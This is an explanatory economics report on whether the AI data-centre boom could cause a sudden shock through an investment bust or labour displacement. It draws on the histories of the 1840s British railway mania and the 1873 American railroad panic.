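# Could AI cause a sudden economic shock? Investment, wages and the record of past technology booms

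## Two ways a new technology can shock an economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work such as writing, programming and analysing images, which until recently only people could do. It runs in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised computers, and a few American companies pay for most of them. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips (capital expenditure), which is more than their operations bring in.

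Economists disagree about whether the AI boom could end in an abrupt shock. One danger is that AI earns less than investors hope and the spending stops. The other is that AI works so well that income moves from workers to the owners of machines before wages and public policy can respond. As precedents for the first danger, the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cites the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than the eventual profits justified, and a recession followed.

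### Moving 3 units out of 100

Capital reallocation is the movement of investment money, equipment and credit from some uses to others, in this case to a new technology. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Households buy 70, the government buys 10, and 20 go into housing and factories. Investors then move 3 of those 20 units into a new technology. Some years later they stop investing in it, and nothing replaces those 3 units.

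| Spending on | Before the boom | During the boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Government purchases | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Housing and factories | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| New technology | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total demand | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Total demand does not change during the boom, although house builders lose orders and equipment makers gain them. When the boom ends, demand falls below 100 because the 3 units do not go straight back into housing and factories. A new factory takes a year or more to plan, and technicians who install computers cannot start laying bricks the following month.

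The first loss causes further losses because the people who earned those 3 units now have less to spend. If they cut their purchases by half a unit for every unit of lost income, the next round takes away 1.5 units and the one after that 0.75. Including the original 3 units, the losses add up to 6, leaving output near 94. The central bank can soften the fall by cutting interest rates, which encourages other borrowers to spend. Some of the loss may also fall on other countries. If foreign firms made three-quarters of the equipment, domestic producers would lose only 0.75 of the original 3 units.

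The American economy of 2026 partly fits this picture. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the economist Jason Furman (2026). Spending on factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. Data centres may not explain all of that drop, because federal subsidies had pushed factory building unusually high a few years earlier. But they could plausibly have contributed by raising interest rates. In a simulation for Furman's *What If?*, the data-centre boom and the accompanying rise in share prices leave the central bank's interest rate about 0.35 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which makes houses and factories more expensive to finance.

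### Who receives the 100 units

The labour share is total pay divided by national income. If workers receive 60 of every 100 units of income, the labour share is 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent is the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Economists agree on this definition but disagree about which figures to use for pay and national income.

Self-employment is one difficulty in measuring labour's share of income. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, gives the example of an Uber driver, whose earnings pay partly for hours at the wheel and partly for the use of the car. Statisticians can credit the driver with the hourly wage of an employee, or assume that the earnings divide between labour and capital as income does elsewhere in the economy. Karabarbounis prefers the second method, but the official American series, which the Bureau of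 Labor Statistics publishes in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), uses the first.

The measured labour share also depends on how economists treat depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose each year. Some subtract it from income, since money needed to replace a worn-out machine can't be consumed. Karabarbounis leaves it in, partly because depreciation is itself an estimate. The choice matters more as firms buy more computers and software, which lose value quickly. Replacing them takes up more of total income, so the labour share before depreciation is subtracted falls even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. A data-centre boom would therefore lower this measure even if no workers lost their jobs.

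Including housing lowers the measured labour share, because almost all income from housing counts as capital income. That income includes the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves, and many of those homeowners are workers.

These choices change the result substantially. In the 2019 American accounts that Karabarbounis reproduces, employees' pay is 53 percent of GDP. Excluding the income of the self-employed and taxes on production, which belong clearly to neither labor nor capital, raises the share to 62 percent, and subtracting depreciation as well raises it to 77 percent. Current figures also depend on the definition. The Bureau's series, which covers businesses outside farming and excludes owner-occupied housing, stood at 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The later *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent,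 in second quarter 2026* puts it a tenth of a point lower. Employees' pay alone, excluding what the self-employed earn, was 49.6 percent of all domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Following one measure over time is therefore safer than comparing levels. All six US measures that Karabarbounis tracks fell between 1946 and 2022, by 4.5 to 9.3 percentage points. The evidence outside the United States is more contested. Karabarbounis finds a worldwide decline of about 6 points since 1980, but Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2019), find that labour shares in the major economies outside the United States were stable after correcting for housing and the self-employed.

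### When returns disappoint

An investment bust is a rapid fall in spending on a technology after investors lower the returns they expect from it. This can happen even if the technology works. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes booms that end in dashed expectations from booms that end in a profitability bust. Expectations are dashed when useful products take longer to arrive than investors assumed. In a profitability bust, customers benefit from the technology, but its builders cannot charge enough to recover their costs. This could happen if ten competing firms sold excellent AI cheaply.

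Once investors lower their expectations, firms cancel orders and share prices fall. Suppliers lose revenue and some cannot repay their loans. The BIS regards the contractors that design and build data centres as especially exposed, because their finances are weak and they depend on a few large customers. Losses on these loans can reduce lending to firms that have nothing to do with the technology. Suppose a lender holds 100 units of loans, 90 funded with borrowed money and 10 with its own. A loss of 3 leaves it with 7 of its own. To restore the old ratio of one unit of its own money to ten of loans, it has to shrink its loans to 70. Lenders that borrow less cut their lending less after the same loss, which is one reason the financing of a boom matters as much as its size.

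Falling share prices affect households directly through the wealth effect, which is the change in their spending that follows a change in the value of shares and other assets. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated it by comparing US areas where residents own many shares with areas where they own few. When the stock market rose, the areas with more share wealth gained jobs in businesses that serve local customers but not in industries that sell to the rest of the country, which suggests that local spending was the cause. They estimate that households spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of four cents for shares, and two cents for housing, though the Banque de France (2026)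 finds no significant short-term effect from house prices.

Econbrowser's *What If?* applies the 26 percent fall of 2000–01 to the $51 trillion that American households held in shares and funds in mid-2025, which gives a loss of $13.3 trillion. Over several years, consumption would drop by about 1.9 percent if households cut spending by three cents for each dollar lost, and by about 3 percent if they cut it by five cents. In the imaginary economy, where households spend 70 units, the lower estimate removes 1.3 units on top of the 3 that investors withdrew.

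Economists disagree about how bad the whole sequence could become. Furman simulated the end of the AI boom, including the loss of the gains in AI shares, with the forecasting model used by staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, far short of a recession. The historical record supports the BIS's more pessimistic view, since the four booms it lists ended in recessions. Credit explains much of the difference. Furman acknowledges that the Fed's model handles the financial system poorly and tends to produce small responses. A bust that mainly hurts shareholders could resemble the simulation, but the model can't represent one that cripples lenders.

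### When the technology works

In the second sequence, the technology succeeds. Firms find that machines or software can do certain tasks more cheaply than people, so they stop hiring for those tasks or dismiss the people who do them. Economists call this displacement. New tasks for people can offset the loss, but they may appear years later, in other places, and require different skills. Meanwhile, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which holds down pay even for those who were never replaced.

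Pay can fall behind output without anyone taking a pay cut. If output rises from 100 to 104 while total pay stays at 60, labour's share of output drops from 60 percent to just under 58 percent. If total pay falls to 57 instead, the share drops to about 55 percent and some households are poorer.

This second case can weaken demand too. Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners 40 percent. At the start, workers spend 54 units and owners 16, for the total of 70 in the table. After the change, workers spend 51.3 of their 57 units and owners 18.8 of their 47. Household purchases rise only to 70.1, although the economy can now produce 4 more units than before. Unless government purchases, exports or investment rise enough to absorb the rest, firms will cut production.

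The BIS considers a long-run version of this problem, in which displaced workers are also lost customers and firms eventually see no reason to automate further, but it notes that large-scale displacement has not happened yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, similarly concludes that AI's effects on jobs and productivity look small so far. The American labour share is at a record low, but this is weak evidence of a larger effect because the decline began decades before the current boom.

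### How a bust could speed up automation

After a bust, the technology is still available, and owners will rent or sell their equipment cheaply. Many firms are also short of revenue and looking for savings. A company that hesitated to replace its clerks in good years, when doing so was expensive and bad for morale, may do it in a slump. Those clerks then look for work when few employers are hiring, which weakens their bargaining position. In this way, an investment bust could set off the displacement of workers.

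A slump will also lead some firms to postpone automation, because new systems cost money to install and firms have little cash and poor access to credit. Whether a slump speeds or slows automation overall probably depends on how much cheap capacity the boom left behind and how much it costs a customer to start using it.

Lower pay can also make a fall in investment more damaging. If owners of capital spend their growing income mostly on more machines, the economy comes to rely on investment to make up for lower household spending.

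### What counts as sudden

A sudden shock is a large change in output, jobs or income within about two years, which is faster than wages, workers and policy normally adjust. Most employers review pay once a year, and a union contract may fix pay for three years. A worker who loses a job may find a similar one within months, but someone whose occupation is shrinking may need years to retrain or move. The Federal Reserve normally sets its interest rate at eight meetings a year, but builders and borrowers take a year or more to respond fully.

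The evidence on share prices suggests that two years is a sensible, if rough, boundary. In Furman's simulation, the damage to growth is concentrated in the first two years. By then, a shock that began in financial markets has reached people's pay. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent rise in share prices, if the central bank does nothing to counter it, raises the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7 percent two years later.

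By this standard the recent decline in the American labour share has been slow. Across Karabarbounis's six measures, the typical fall between 1996 and 2022 was 2.2 percentage points a decade, or less than half a point every two years. A drop of 3 points in two years would be about seven times as fast.

### Five questions for each case

Railway manias and automatic telephone exchanges look very different, but the same five questions apply to both. The first is how large the change was. Measuring it as a share of output or employment allows comparison across centuries, and it helps to separate total spending from the part above its usual level. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, which is 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend. Only those 1.3 points would disappear if investment returned to normal.

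The harm from a bust depends on how investors financed the boom, how fast it ended and who lost. Shareholders who lose 3 units are poorer by 3, whereas the lender in the earlier example cut its loans by 30. A loss of 3 units spread over ten years leaves time for house building to recover, but the same loss in twelve months does not. The losers may be shareholders, lenders, the people who built the equipment or the people it replaced, and some of them can wait much longer than others for better times.

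The last question is whether the technology kept spreading afterwards, which economists call diffusion. Railways made many canals redundant, as EconoFact notes, while the internet kept growing after dot-com shares crashed. Where diffusion continues, investors' losses may end long before workers feel the technology's full effect.

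## The British railway boom of the 1840s

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line in Britain, opened in 1830, and from 1835 it paid shareholders 9 to 10 percent a year on the money they had put in. According to Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), about sixty more railways followed within a decade. Investors had backed most of them during a boom in 1836 and 1837. Share prices then slumped, and the investments looked foolish until the lines opened and began to pay. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *This time is different* (2010), describes the boom as wildly speculative but still profitable for investors. When railway shares began to climb again in 1843, this recent experience gave investors a reason to doubt the sceptics.

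### Cheap money and rising dividends

Good harvests from 1842 to 1844 had left the public with money to invest, and safe investments paid little. In April 1844 the British government's 3 percent bonds reached their face value for the first time in over a century. Huang and Thomas, two current Bank of England staff, explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* that the Bank, then a privately owned company, cut its lending rate from 4 to 2.5 percent to win business from other banks.

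The railways were doing well. They cut fares, and between 1843 and 1846 third-class traffic on the ten largest lines nearly tripled. Their receipts from passengers and from goods each rose by just over 40 percent, while the length of their track grew by only 25 percent. Campbell calculates that the established companies' average dividend rose from 4.4 percent of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847.

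Government policy also encouraged investors. In 1844 William Gladstone, the minister for trade, proposed a law that would have capped railway profits and let the state buy out companies that earned too much. After the companies objected, he postponed both measures for at least 21 years. *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller, 2024) finds that news of this and other business-friendly laws accounts for 58.7 percent of the rise in railway shares between January 1844 and August 1845. The laws may have caused a smaller share of the rise, because the market was also rising for other reasons.

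Every new line needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit plans by the end of November for the session that began the next year. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Atta-Darkua and colleagues give slightly different totals. Many schemes never reached Parliament. *The Times* counted 1,263 new projects in 1845.

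Railway share prices peaked on 8 August 1845. They fell 18 percent by the end of November, according to the index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012), as potato blight spread and the Bank of England raised its rate. But promoters had already drawn up their plans for new lines, and the largest batch reached Parliament that November. In 1846, with share prices well below their peak, Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of railway, more than in any other year.

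### A small deposit and a long debt

The companies could launch so many schemes at once because investors did not have to pay for their shares in full at the start. If a new railway offered shares at £20 each, a buyer might put down a £2 deposit and promise to pay the other £18 when the company asked for it. These requests were known as calls, and a share not yet fully paid for was a part-paid share. An investor with £100 in savings could subscribe for 50 shares, which would commit him to paying another £900.

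If investors expect a fully paid £20 share to be worth £22, a share on which only £2 has been paid is worth £4, because the buyer must still pay the remaining £18. An investor who put £100 into these part-paid shares now holds shares worth £200. The table shows the results at other prices, ignoring interest.

| Value of a fully paid share | Value of a part-paid share | Value of 50 part-paid shares |
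|---|---|---|
| £22 | £4 | £200 |
| £20 | £2 | £100 |
| £18 | £0 | £0 |
| £16 | −£2 | −£100 |

An investor who puts down a £2 deposit on a £20 railway share doubles his money if the price rises 10 percent and loses it all if the price falls 10 percent. If the price falls 20 percent, he loses his deposit and must still pay £18 for a share worth £16.

Campbell (2011) calculates in *Bubbles and Leverage* that subscribers to new railways in 1845 who sold on the first day of trading made an average of 107 percent more than the railway index. If they had paid for their shares in full, they would have made about 7 percent.

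If the company then starts building and calls for £3 a share, the investor owes £150 that he does not have. He must sell some shares, in this company or another, while thousands of others in the same position are selling too. Campbell examined 971 calls between 1843 and 1850 and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7 percent relative to other railway shares in the week of a call. Shares had recovered about half of that loss after five weeks, which suggests that some of the selling came from investors temporarily rushing to raise cash.

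An investor could also refuse to pay. The company could then sue for the money or, after some months, confiscate the shares. Assuming companies allowed four months to pay, investors defaulted 19 percent of the time when a share was worth less than the call, compared with 8.5 percent otherwise. Most investors did pay, so companies kept receiving money long after the excitement had ended.

| Year | Miles authorised | Paid on new companies' shares by year end | Still owing at year end |
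|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | £3.7 million | £35.9 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £15.6 million | £142.4 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £24.8 million | £104.2 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £36.0 million | £58.4 million |

The mileage comes from Odlyzko and the share figures from Campbell, who covers only new companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. At the end of 1845, investors in those companies had promised to pay a further sum of almost three times the national government's annual budget of about £50 million. This debt then shrank, partly because investors paid it and partly because many of the companies were no longer listed.

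### Two more years of construction

Spending on railways peaked in 1847, two years after share prices began to fall. According to Campbell, Mitchell's *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* (1964) estimates railway investment at 5.7 percent of GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848. Odlyzko puts the 1847 spending at about £44 million. The 1847 share of GDP is more than two and a half times the 2.5 percent that Furman gives for American data centres.

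Odlyzko finds that in 1847 about twice as many men were building railways as were serving in the British Army. Since the army had well over 100,000 men, this implies more than 200,000 construction workers. They did not all lose their jobs at once. Mitchell notes that contractors tried to keep their crews together just after the boom, so the number of men per mile of line under construction rose above 60.

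In the simple economy of the previous section, all investment in the new technology came out of housing and factories. Mitchell thinks the railways also drew on extra saving by people who wanted shares and on money that investors brought home from abroad. Other investment did fall, but probably mostly in businesses' stocks of goods. Merchants can rebuild their stocks within months, but those with less working capital were more exposed when credit soon became scarce.

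### What caused the crisis of 1847

In 1847 Britain had a financial panic so severe that the government suspended its own banking law. The events that led directly to it began with the food supply. The railways fit poorly as the cause because the panic came more than two years after railway shares peaked, while railway construction was at its busiest.

The 1846 harvest failed in Ireland and England, and Britain had to import large amounts of grain. The trade deficit grew from £19.0 million in 1845 to £41.6 million in 1847, and the price of wheat rose by more than a third (Dornbusch and Frenkel, 1984, *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England*). Importers got gold from the Bank of England to pay foreign sellers.

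Under the Bank Charter Act of 1844, the Bank of England could issue only £14 million of notes without gold to back them, so the permitted supply of notes shrank when gold left the country. Early in 1847 the Bank delayed this effect by continuing to lend at low rates out of its reserve of notes. By April that reserve was dangerously low. The Bank suddenly raised its rate and restricted its lending, and even the soundest firms could not borrow at home. Higher interest rates attracted gold from abroad, and this first panic passed.

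The second was worse. Merchants had agreed in advance to buy grain at high prices, but the 1847 harvest looked good and prices collapsed before delivery. More than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the losses spread to the firms that had financed them. In the week of 17 October the Royal Bank of Liverpool and three other banks closed, and the Bank of England's reserve, which had been £8 million in January, fell below £2 million. On 25 October the government promised to protect the Bank if it broke the legal limit on notes. The panic ended almost immediately and the Bank never had to exceed the limit, so much of the final rush must have come from fear that notes would run out.

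The railways did contribute, mainly through calls. The economist John Stuart Mill, quoted by Dornbusch and Frenkel, argued that payments for imported food and cotton drained the loan market while railway companies were also drawing on it. The calls could tighten credit even without a bad harvest. In February 1846, before that year's harvest failed, difficulty finding cash for calls had already pushed the market interest rate to 5 percent, according to The Peel Web, a history site. Railway losses had also weakened many firms, which made lenders more nervous.

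A parliamentary committee listed railway spending among several causes. David M. Evans's *Commercial Crisis 1847-48* (1848) treats the railway mania and the "food and money panic" as separate episodes, and Dornbusch and Frenkel describe the harvest failure as the origin of the crisis and the railways as its background. Their account seems right. Without the harvest failure, the railways would probably have caused expensive credit and a long decline in share prices, as they had since 1845, but the grain merchants would not have collapsed. The Bank's abrupt change of policy and the rigid limit on notes then turned a shortage of credit into a panic.

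### The long fall in dividends

Railway investment fell by 2 percentage points of GDP in 1848, a large change for a single year. In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Even so, they spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko argues that companies finished half-built lines because a small return was better than none.

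As the new lines opened, dividends fell. On the ten largest railways, receipts rose 44 percent between 1847 and 1850 but mileage rose 110 percent, so each mile earned about a third less. The average dividend dropped from 7.3 percent to 2.9 percent. Some of the new track competed directly with the old. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, Campbell and Turner argue that established companies built and bought extra lines to keep rivals out of their territory. If so, each company had a sensible reason to expand, even though the expansion hurt shareholders as a group.

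Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares reached its lowest point on 19 April 1850, almost five years after its peak and 66 percent below it. Campbell calculates that someone who bought shares in the established railway companies at the peak and held them until the end of 1850 lost about 44 percent, even after counting dividends. Shares outside the railway industry ended 1850 close to where they had been in August 1845. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had started at £50, reached £120 and fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

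Almost all the capital came from private investors, most of them individuals, whereas American railroads a generation later depended heavily on bonds and banks. Losses therefore fell mainly on people who could cut their spending but had few creditors who could fail as a result. This helps to explain why the large fall in share prices took so long to harm the economy, and why the bank closures of 1847 came in a panic that began with grain.

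Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847. Track in use increased from 2,057 miles in 1843 to 6,123 in 1850, according to Mitchell's later statistics, which Campbell cites. Companies completed some of the remaining lines in the 1850s, but about a third of the authorised mileage was never built, according to the wiki entry *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*.

### Experienced investors and mistaken forecasts

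Odlyzko believes that investors in the 1840s suffered from a "collective hallucination". He argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little traffic to earn the profits they expected. He compares 1836 estimates for six prominent railways with the results in 1843 and shows that forecasters in the 1830s had been remarkably accurate. In the 1840s, however, investors accepted estimates that were far too high, and engineers' cost forecasts were also unreliable. The mania had powerful critics, but the most influential misunderstood the danger, and Odlyzko thinks their warnings may even have stimulated investment.

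The finance scholars Campbell and Turner tested the popular idea that amateurs drove the boom. They used lists, printed by Parliament, of subscribers to new railways and their occupations. Merchants supplied 31 percent of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers another 34 percent. Women and clergymen, often portrayed as naive investors, supplied 1.2 percent. Nearly a third of the Scottish subscribers also owned bank shares, so they were not new to the stock market. Directors of established railways supplied 15 percent of the total.

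The second list, from 1846, leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and neither list shows who bought shares later, when prices were higher. Small and inexperienced investors may have bought then. However, the first list includes subscribers of every size, and clergymen and women account for only 2 percent of its capital. Campbell and Turner also traced the shareholders of the Great Western Railway through 1843, 1845 and 1848. Many more lost than gained. Women and inexperienced investors were especially likely to lose, while merchants were more likely to gain.

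Campbell then tested whether railway shares were overpriced by comparing them, in each week from 1843 to 1850, with the shares of 22 large companies outside the industry, including banks, insurers and canals. On dividends alone, the railways looked overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks. Once he allowed for how much dividends actually grew over the following two years, they didn't look overpriced in any week. When he allowed for six years of growth, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks. He concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted, because they foresaw the rise in dividends up to 1847 but missed the fall that came after it.

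The new companies' shares were even cheaper relative to expected dividends. A dividend of about 5.3 percent would have justified their highest prices, when their prospectuses promised an average of 7.9 percent and the established lines were on course to pay 7.3 percent. By the end of 1850, even the established lines were paying only 2.9 percent.

Much of this evidence is compatible with Odlyzko's view. Merchants and railway directors can share a delusion, and a price that is reasonable given a forecast is still wrong if the forecast is bad. The main disagreement is whether anyone in 1845 could have known better. Campbell points out several things that made forecasting hard: most railways had been paying dividends only since 1840, the first reports of potato blight appeared in September 1845, and some companies were hiding their true finances. But the biggest lasting cause of lower dividends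 was too much track, and investors could follow the mileage that Parliament was authorising. Campbell's own figures show that dividends had also fallen when many new lines opened after the boom of the 1830s. Odlyzko's argument is stronger on this point, although an investor in 1845 could not have known which of the hundreds of planned lines would be finished.

### The network afterwards

Railway traffic kept growing. Passenger journeys tripled between 1842 and 1850, to 73 million, and reached 1.1 billion in 1900, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). Freight grew from about 38 million tons in 1850 to 420 million in 1900. The network only tripled in length over those fifty years, so each mile carried about five times as many passengers and almost four times as much freight. The traffic that investors had expected in 1845 eventually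 came, but much too late for most of them.

Some of the track was wasteful. The economic historian Mark Casson, whose work Campbell cites, argues that companies duplicated one another's routes and that a better plan would have served the country with fewer lines. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the system was inefficient but doubts that a government planner in the 1840s would have done better, since the experts of the time shared the mistaken ideas about demand. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put the usual defence of the mania, that Britain at least got its railways, to Odlyzko, Turner and Turner's co-author William Quinn, who were less positive about it.

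Shareholders waited a long time for their returns. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but commercially "great failures". Investors were reluctant to buy ordinary railway shares, so the companies raised money through bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. By the early 1860s the companies that managed to raise money this way were earning what investors had expected in the 1840s, but profitability declined again from the 1870s. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the first but had opaque accounts and new kinds of securities that made it harder for investors to see what they were paying for.

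## American railroads and the panic of 1873

American railroads relied much more on bonds than British railways had in the 1840s. British investors mostly held shares, and a company whose profits disappeared could stop paying them dividends. A bond is a tradable loan on which the company promises fixed interest every year and repayment on a set date. If it misses a payment, the lenders can ask a court to take control of the railroad away from its managers.

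Interest also fell due before there was traffic to pay for it. A company that borrowed $100 at 7 percent to build a line over three years would owe $21 in interest by the time the line was finished. Companies often had to borrow that money too, so they depended on selling new bonds every year. Schiffman (2001) argues in *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929* that this reliance on debt contributed to the financial crises of 1857, 1873 and 1893.

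### New track and free land

Railroad building grew quickly after the Civil War ended in 1865. The table shows the miles added to the network each year, from *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Year | Miles added | Year | Miles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 2,249 | 1874 | 2,117 |
| 1868 | 2,979 | 1875 | 1,711 |
| 1869 | 4,615 | 1876 | 2,712 |
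| 1870 | 6,078 | 1877 | 2,274 |
| 1871 | 7,379 | 1878 | 2,665 |
| 1872 | 5,870 | 1879 | 4,809 |
| 1873 | 4,097 | 1880 | 6,706 |

The World Bank (2026), which compares this boom with the growing debts of today's AI companies, puts railroad spending in the 1860s at about 2 percent of GDP, less than a third of the share British railways reached in 1847. The bank's figure of 33,000 miles built between 1868 and 1871 looks wrong, since the annual series adds up to that total only over the seven years from 1867 to 1873.

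Many of the new lines crossed country with few people and little freight. To attract builders, Congress gave some companies blocks of public land along their routes, which they could sell to settlers or use as collateral for loans. The Northern Pacific, which planned a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, received grants of nearly 40 million acres, an area almost the size of Florida. But the land was worth little until trains ran past it, so the company could not sell it to get through a bad year.

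Cotter (2016), in *Essays on Finance and Real Activity during the U.S. National Banking Period*, finds that land grants made a railroad more likely to fail. The grants may have tempted companies to build too early. The routes could also explain part of the link, because Congress gave land for lines that private investors considered too risky.

### Jay Cooke and the Northern Pacific

Jay Cooke's Philadelphia bank became famous during the Civil War by selling government bonds to the public. By 1869 it had moved into railroads and taken on the financing of the Northern Pacific. The government gave the railroad land but no loans, so Cooke had to find private buyers for its bonds. His attempt to sell them in Europe collapsed when France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and he turned to small American savers like those who had bought his war bonds.

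The bonds sold too slowly to cover the cost of construction, which suffered from engineering problems and poor management. In 1872 a scandal broke over the Union Pacific, part of the first transcontinental line. Its insiders had used a construction company called Crédit Mobilier to inflate costs and collect larger subsidies. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), the scandal damaged investors' confidence in railroads generally and made Congress much less willing to support new ones.

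Cooke's bank covered the gap by lending the railroad its own depositors' money. In the autumn of 1872 one of the partners, Fahnestock, objected that this was cruel to the depositors and that the railroad should borrow in the market at whatever price it could get. A near panic that September had already made this impossible. The bank now could not recover its large loan until the railroad was finished, but its depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

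### How country money reached Wall Street

Other banks had lent against railroad securities without backing any particular railroad, and the rules on bank reserves drew money from across the country into this lending. National banks, which held federal charters, had to keep reserves against their notes and deposits, but could count their deposits in bigger banks toward those reserves.

A country bank with $100 of notes and deposits needed $15 in reserve. It could keep $6 in its own vault and deposit the other $9 with a bank in a city such as Chicago. The Chicago bank needed a reserve of $2.25 against the $9, and it could deposit half of that with a New York bank, which had to keep a quarter of the deposit in cash. If every bank held the minimum, the three banks together had only about $7.40 in cash to back the original $100.

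In *Panic and propagation in 1873*, Ladley and Rousseau (2018) report that New York's national banks owed other national banks $71.6 million just before the crisis, more than four times what Boston's owed. New York banks had put about 30 percent of their $199 million in loans into call loans, which the lender could demand back at any time. Most of these went to stock market traders, who pledged securities as collateral. One bank could collect its call loans within a day, but if all the banks tried at once, the traders would have to sell their securities together, and prices could fall too low to repay the loans.

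### September 1873

Railroad building was shrinking well before the panic. American railroads laid 1,052 miles of main-line track between April and June 1873, down from 2,159 miles in the same months of 1872, according to FRED's *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*. In May the Vienna stock market crashed, and European investors began selling American railroad bonds, according to Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*. Their sales lowered the price of existing bonds, which made new ones harder to sell.

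Several New York firms failed from 8 September onwards, but newspapers paid them little attention. By then, Cooke's depositors had begun to withdraw their money. On Thursday 18 September his bank suspended payments in New York and Philadelphia, with a notice that referred to unease about "all houses closely identified with new railroad enterprises". The *New-York Tribune*, in an article reproduced in *Jay Cooke & Company (Philadelphia, PA)*, reported that the firm owed between three and five million dollars. Even if that early estimate was several times too low, the debt was small beside the $199 million that New York's banks had lent. The failure frightened people because Cooke had been one of the most trusted bankers in the country.

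Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks over the next two days. On Saturday 20 September the New York Stock Exchange closed for the first time in its history and stayed closed for ten days.

The United States had no central bank. The New York Clearing House, an association through which 60 banks settled payments with one another, took over part of the job that the Bank of England had done in 1847. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*, a bank short of cash pledged some of its loans or securities and received certificates, which the other members had to accept in place of cash. The borrowing bank paid 7 percent interest, and all the members shared the loss if it could not repay. The banks also agreed to pool their cash. The Clearing House issued $26.6 million of certificates in total, starting on 22 September.

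This saved cash in payments between banks, but depositors kept withdrawing it. The Clearing House banks' reserves of paper money fell from $33.8 million on 20 September to $15.8 million on 24 September. That day the Clearing House agreed that banks could meet large withdrawals with certified cheques, which customers could deposit at other banks but not turn into cash. Reserves reached their lowest point, $5.8 million, on 14 October. At the worst point the banks had lost 38 percent of their deposits. They appear to have resumed normal payments on 1 November.

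Only 101 banks in the country, fewer than 2 in 100, closed as a direct result of the panic. Ladley and Rousseau used balance sheets from all 1,976 national banks to estimate which banks held deposits with each other, then simulated withdrawals like those of 1873. They found that losses on these deposits would have brought down many banks only if the shock had been unrealistically large. Most of the damage came from a shortage of cash rather than from these losses.

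### Failing railroads and idle mills

Builders laid 733 miles of track from October to December 1873, down from 2,013 in the same months of 1872, and only 303 in the following quarter. Counts of railroad bankruptcies vary. ESC13, a Texas education service, repeats the common figure of 89 out of 364 railroads within two years, but another tally lists about 115 by September 1874. If the total of 364 is right, just under a quarter of the railroads failed by the first count and nearly a third by the second.

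The iron industry lost a great deal of business. At 56 pounds a yard, a common weight at the time, the rails for a mile of single track weighed about 88 tons. The fall in annual railroad construction between 1871 and 1875 would therefore have cut rail orders by roughly 500,000 tons a year, not counting the iron for bridges and locomotives.

The slump also reached industries that had little to do with railroads. In October 1873 cotton mills in Massachusetts were cutting production, although no bank in the state had failed. Hilt (2018), in *Banks, Insider Connections, and Industrialization in New England*, uses this to test whether scarce credit was hurting ordinary firms. About 59 percent of the state's non-financial corporations had a bank director on their board, which probably made it easier to borrow. These corporations survived at higher rates and grew faster than the rest. Hilt estimates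 that without such connections, the total assets of the state's corporations would have been 35 percent lower in 1881. Bankers may have joined the boards of sounder companies, but when Hilt controls for size, debt and credit ratings, the effect becomes smaller but does not disappear.

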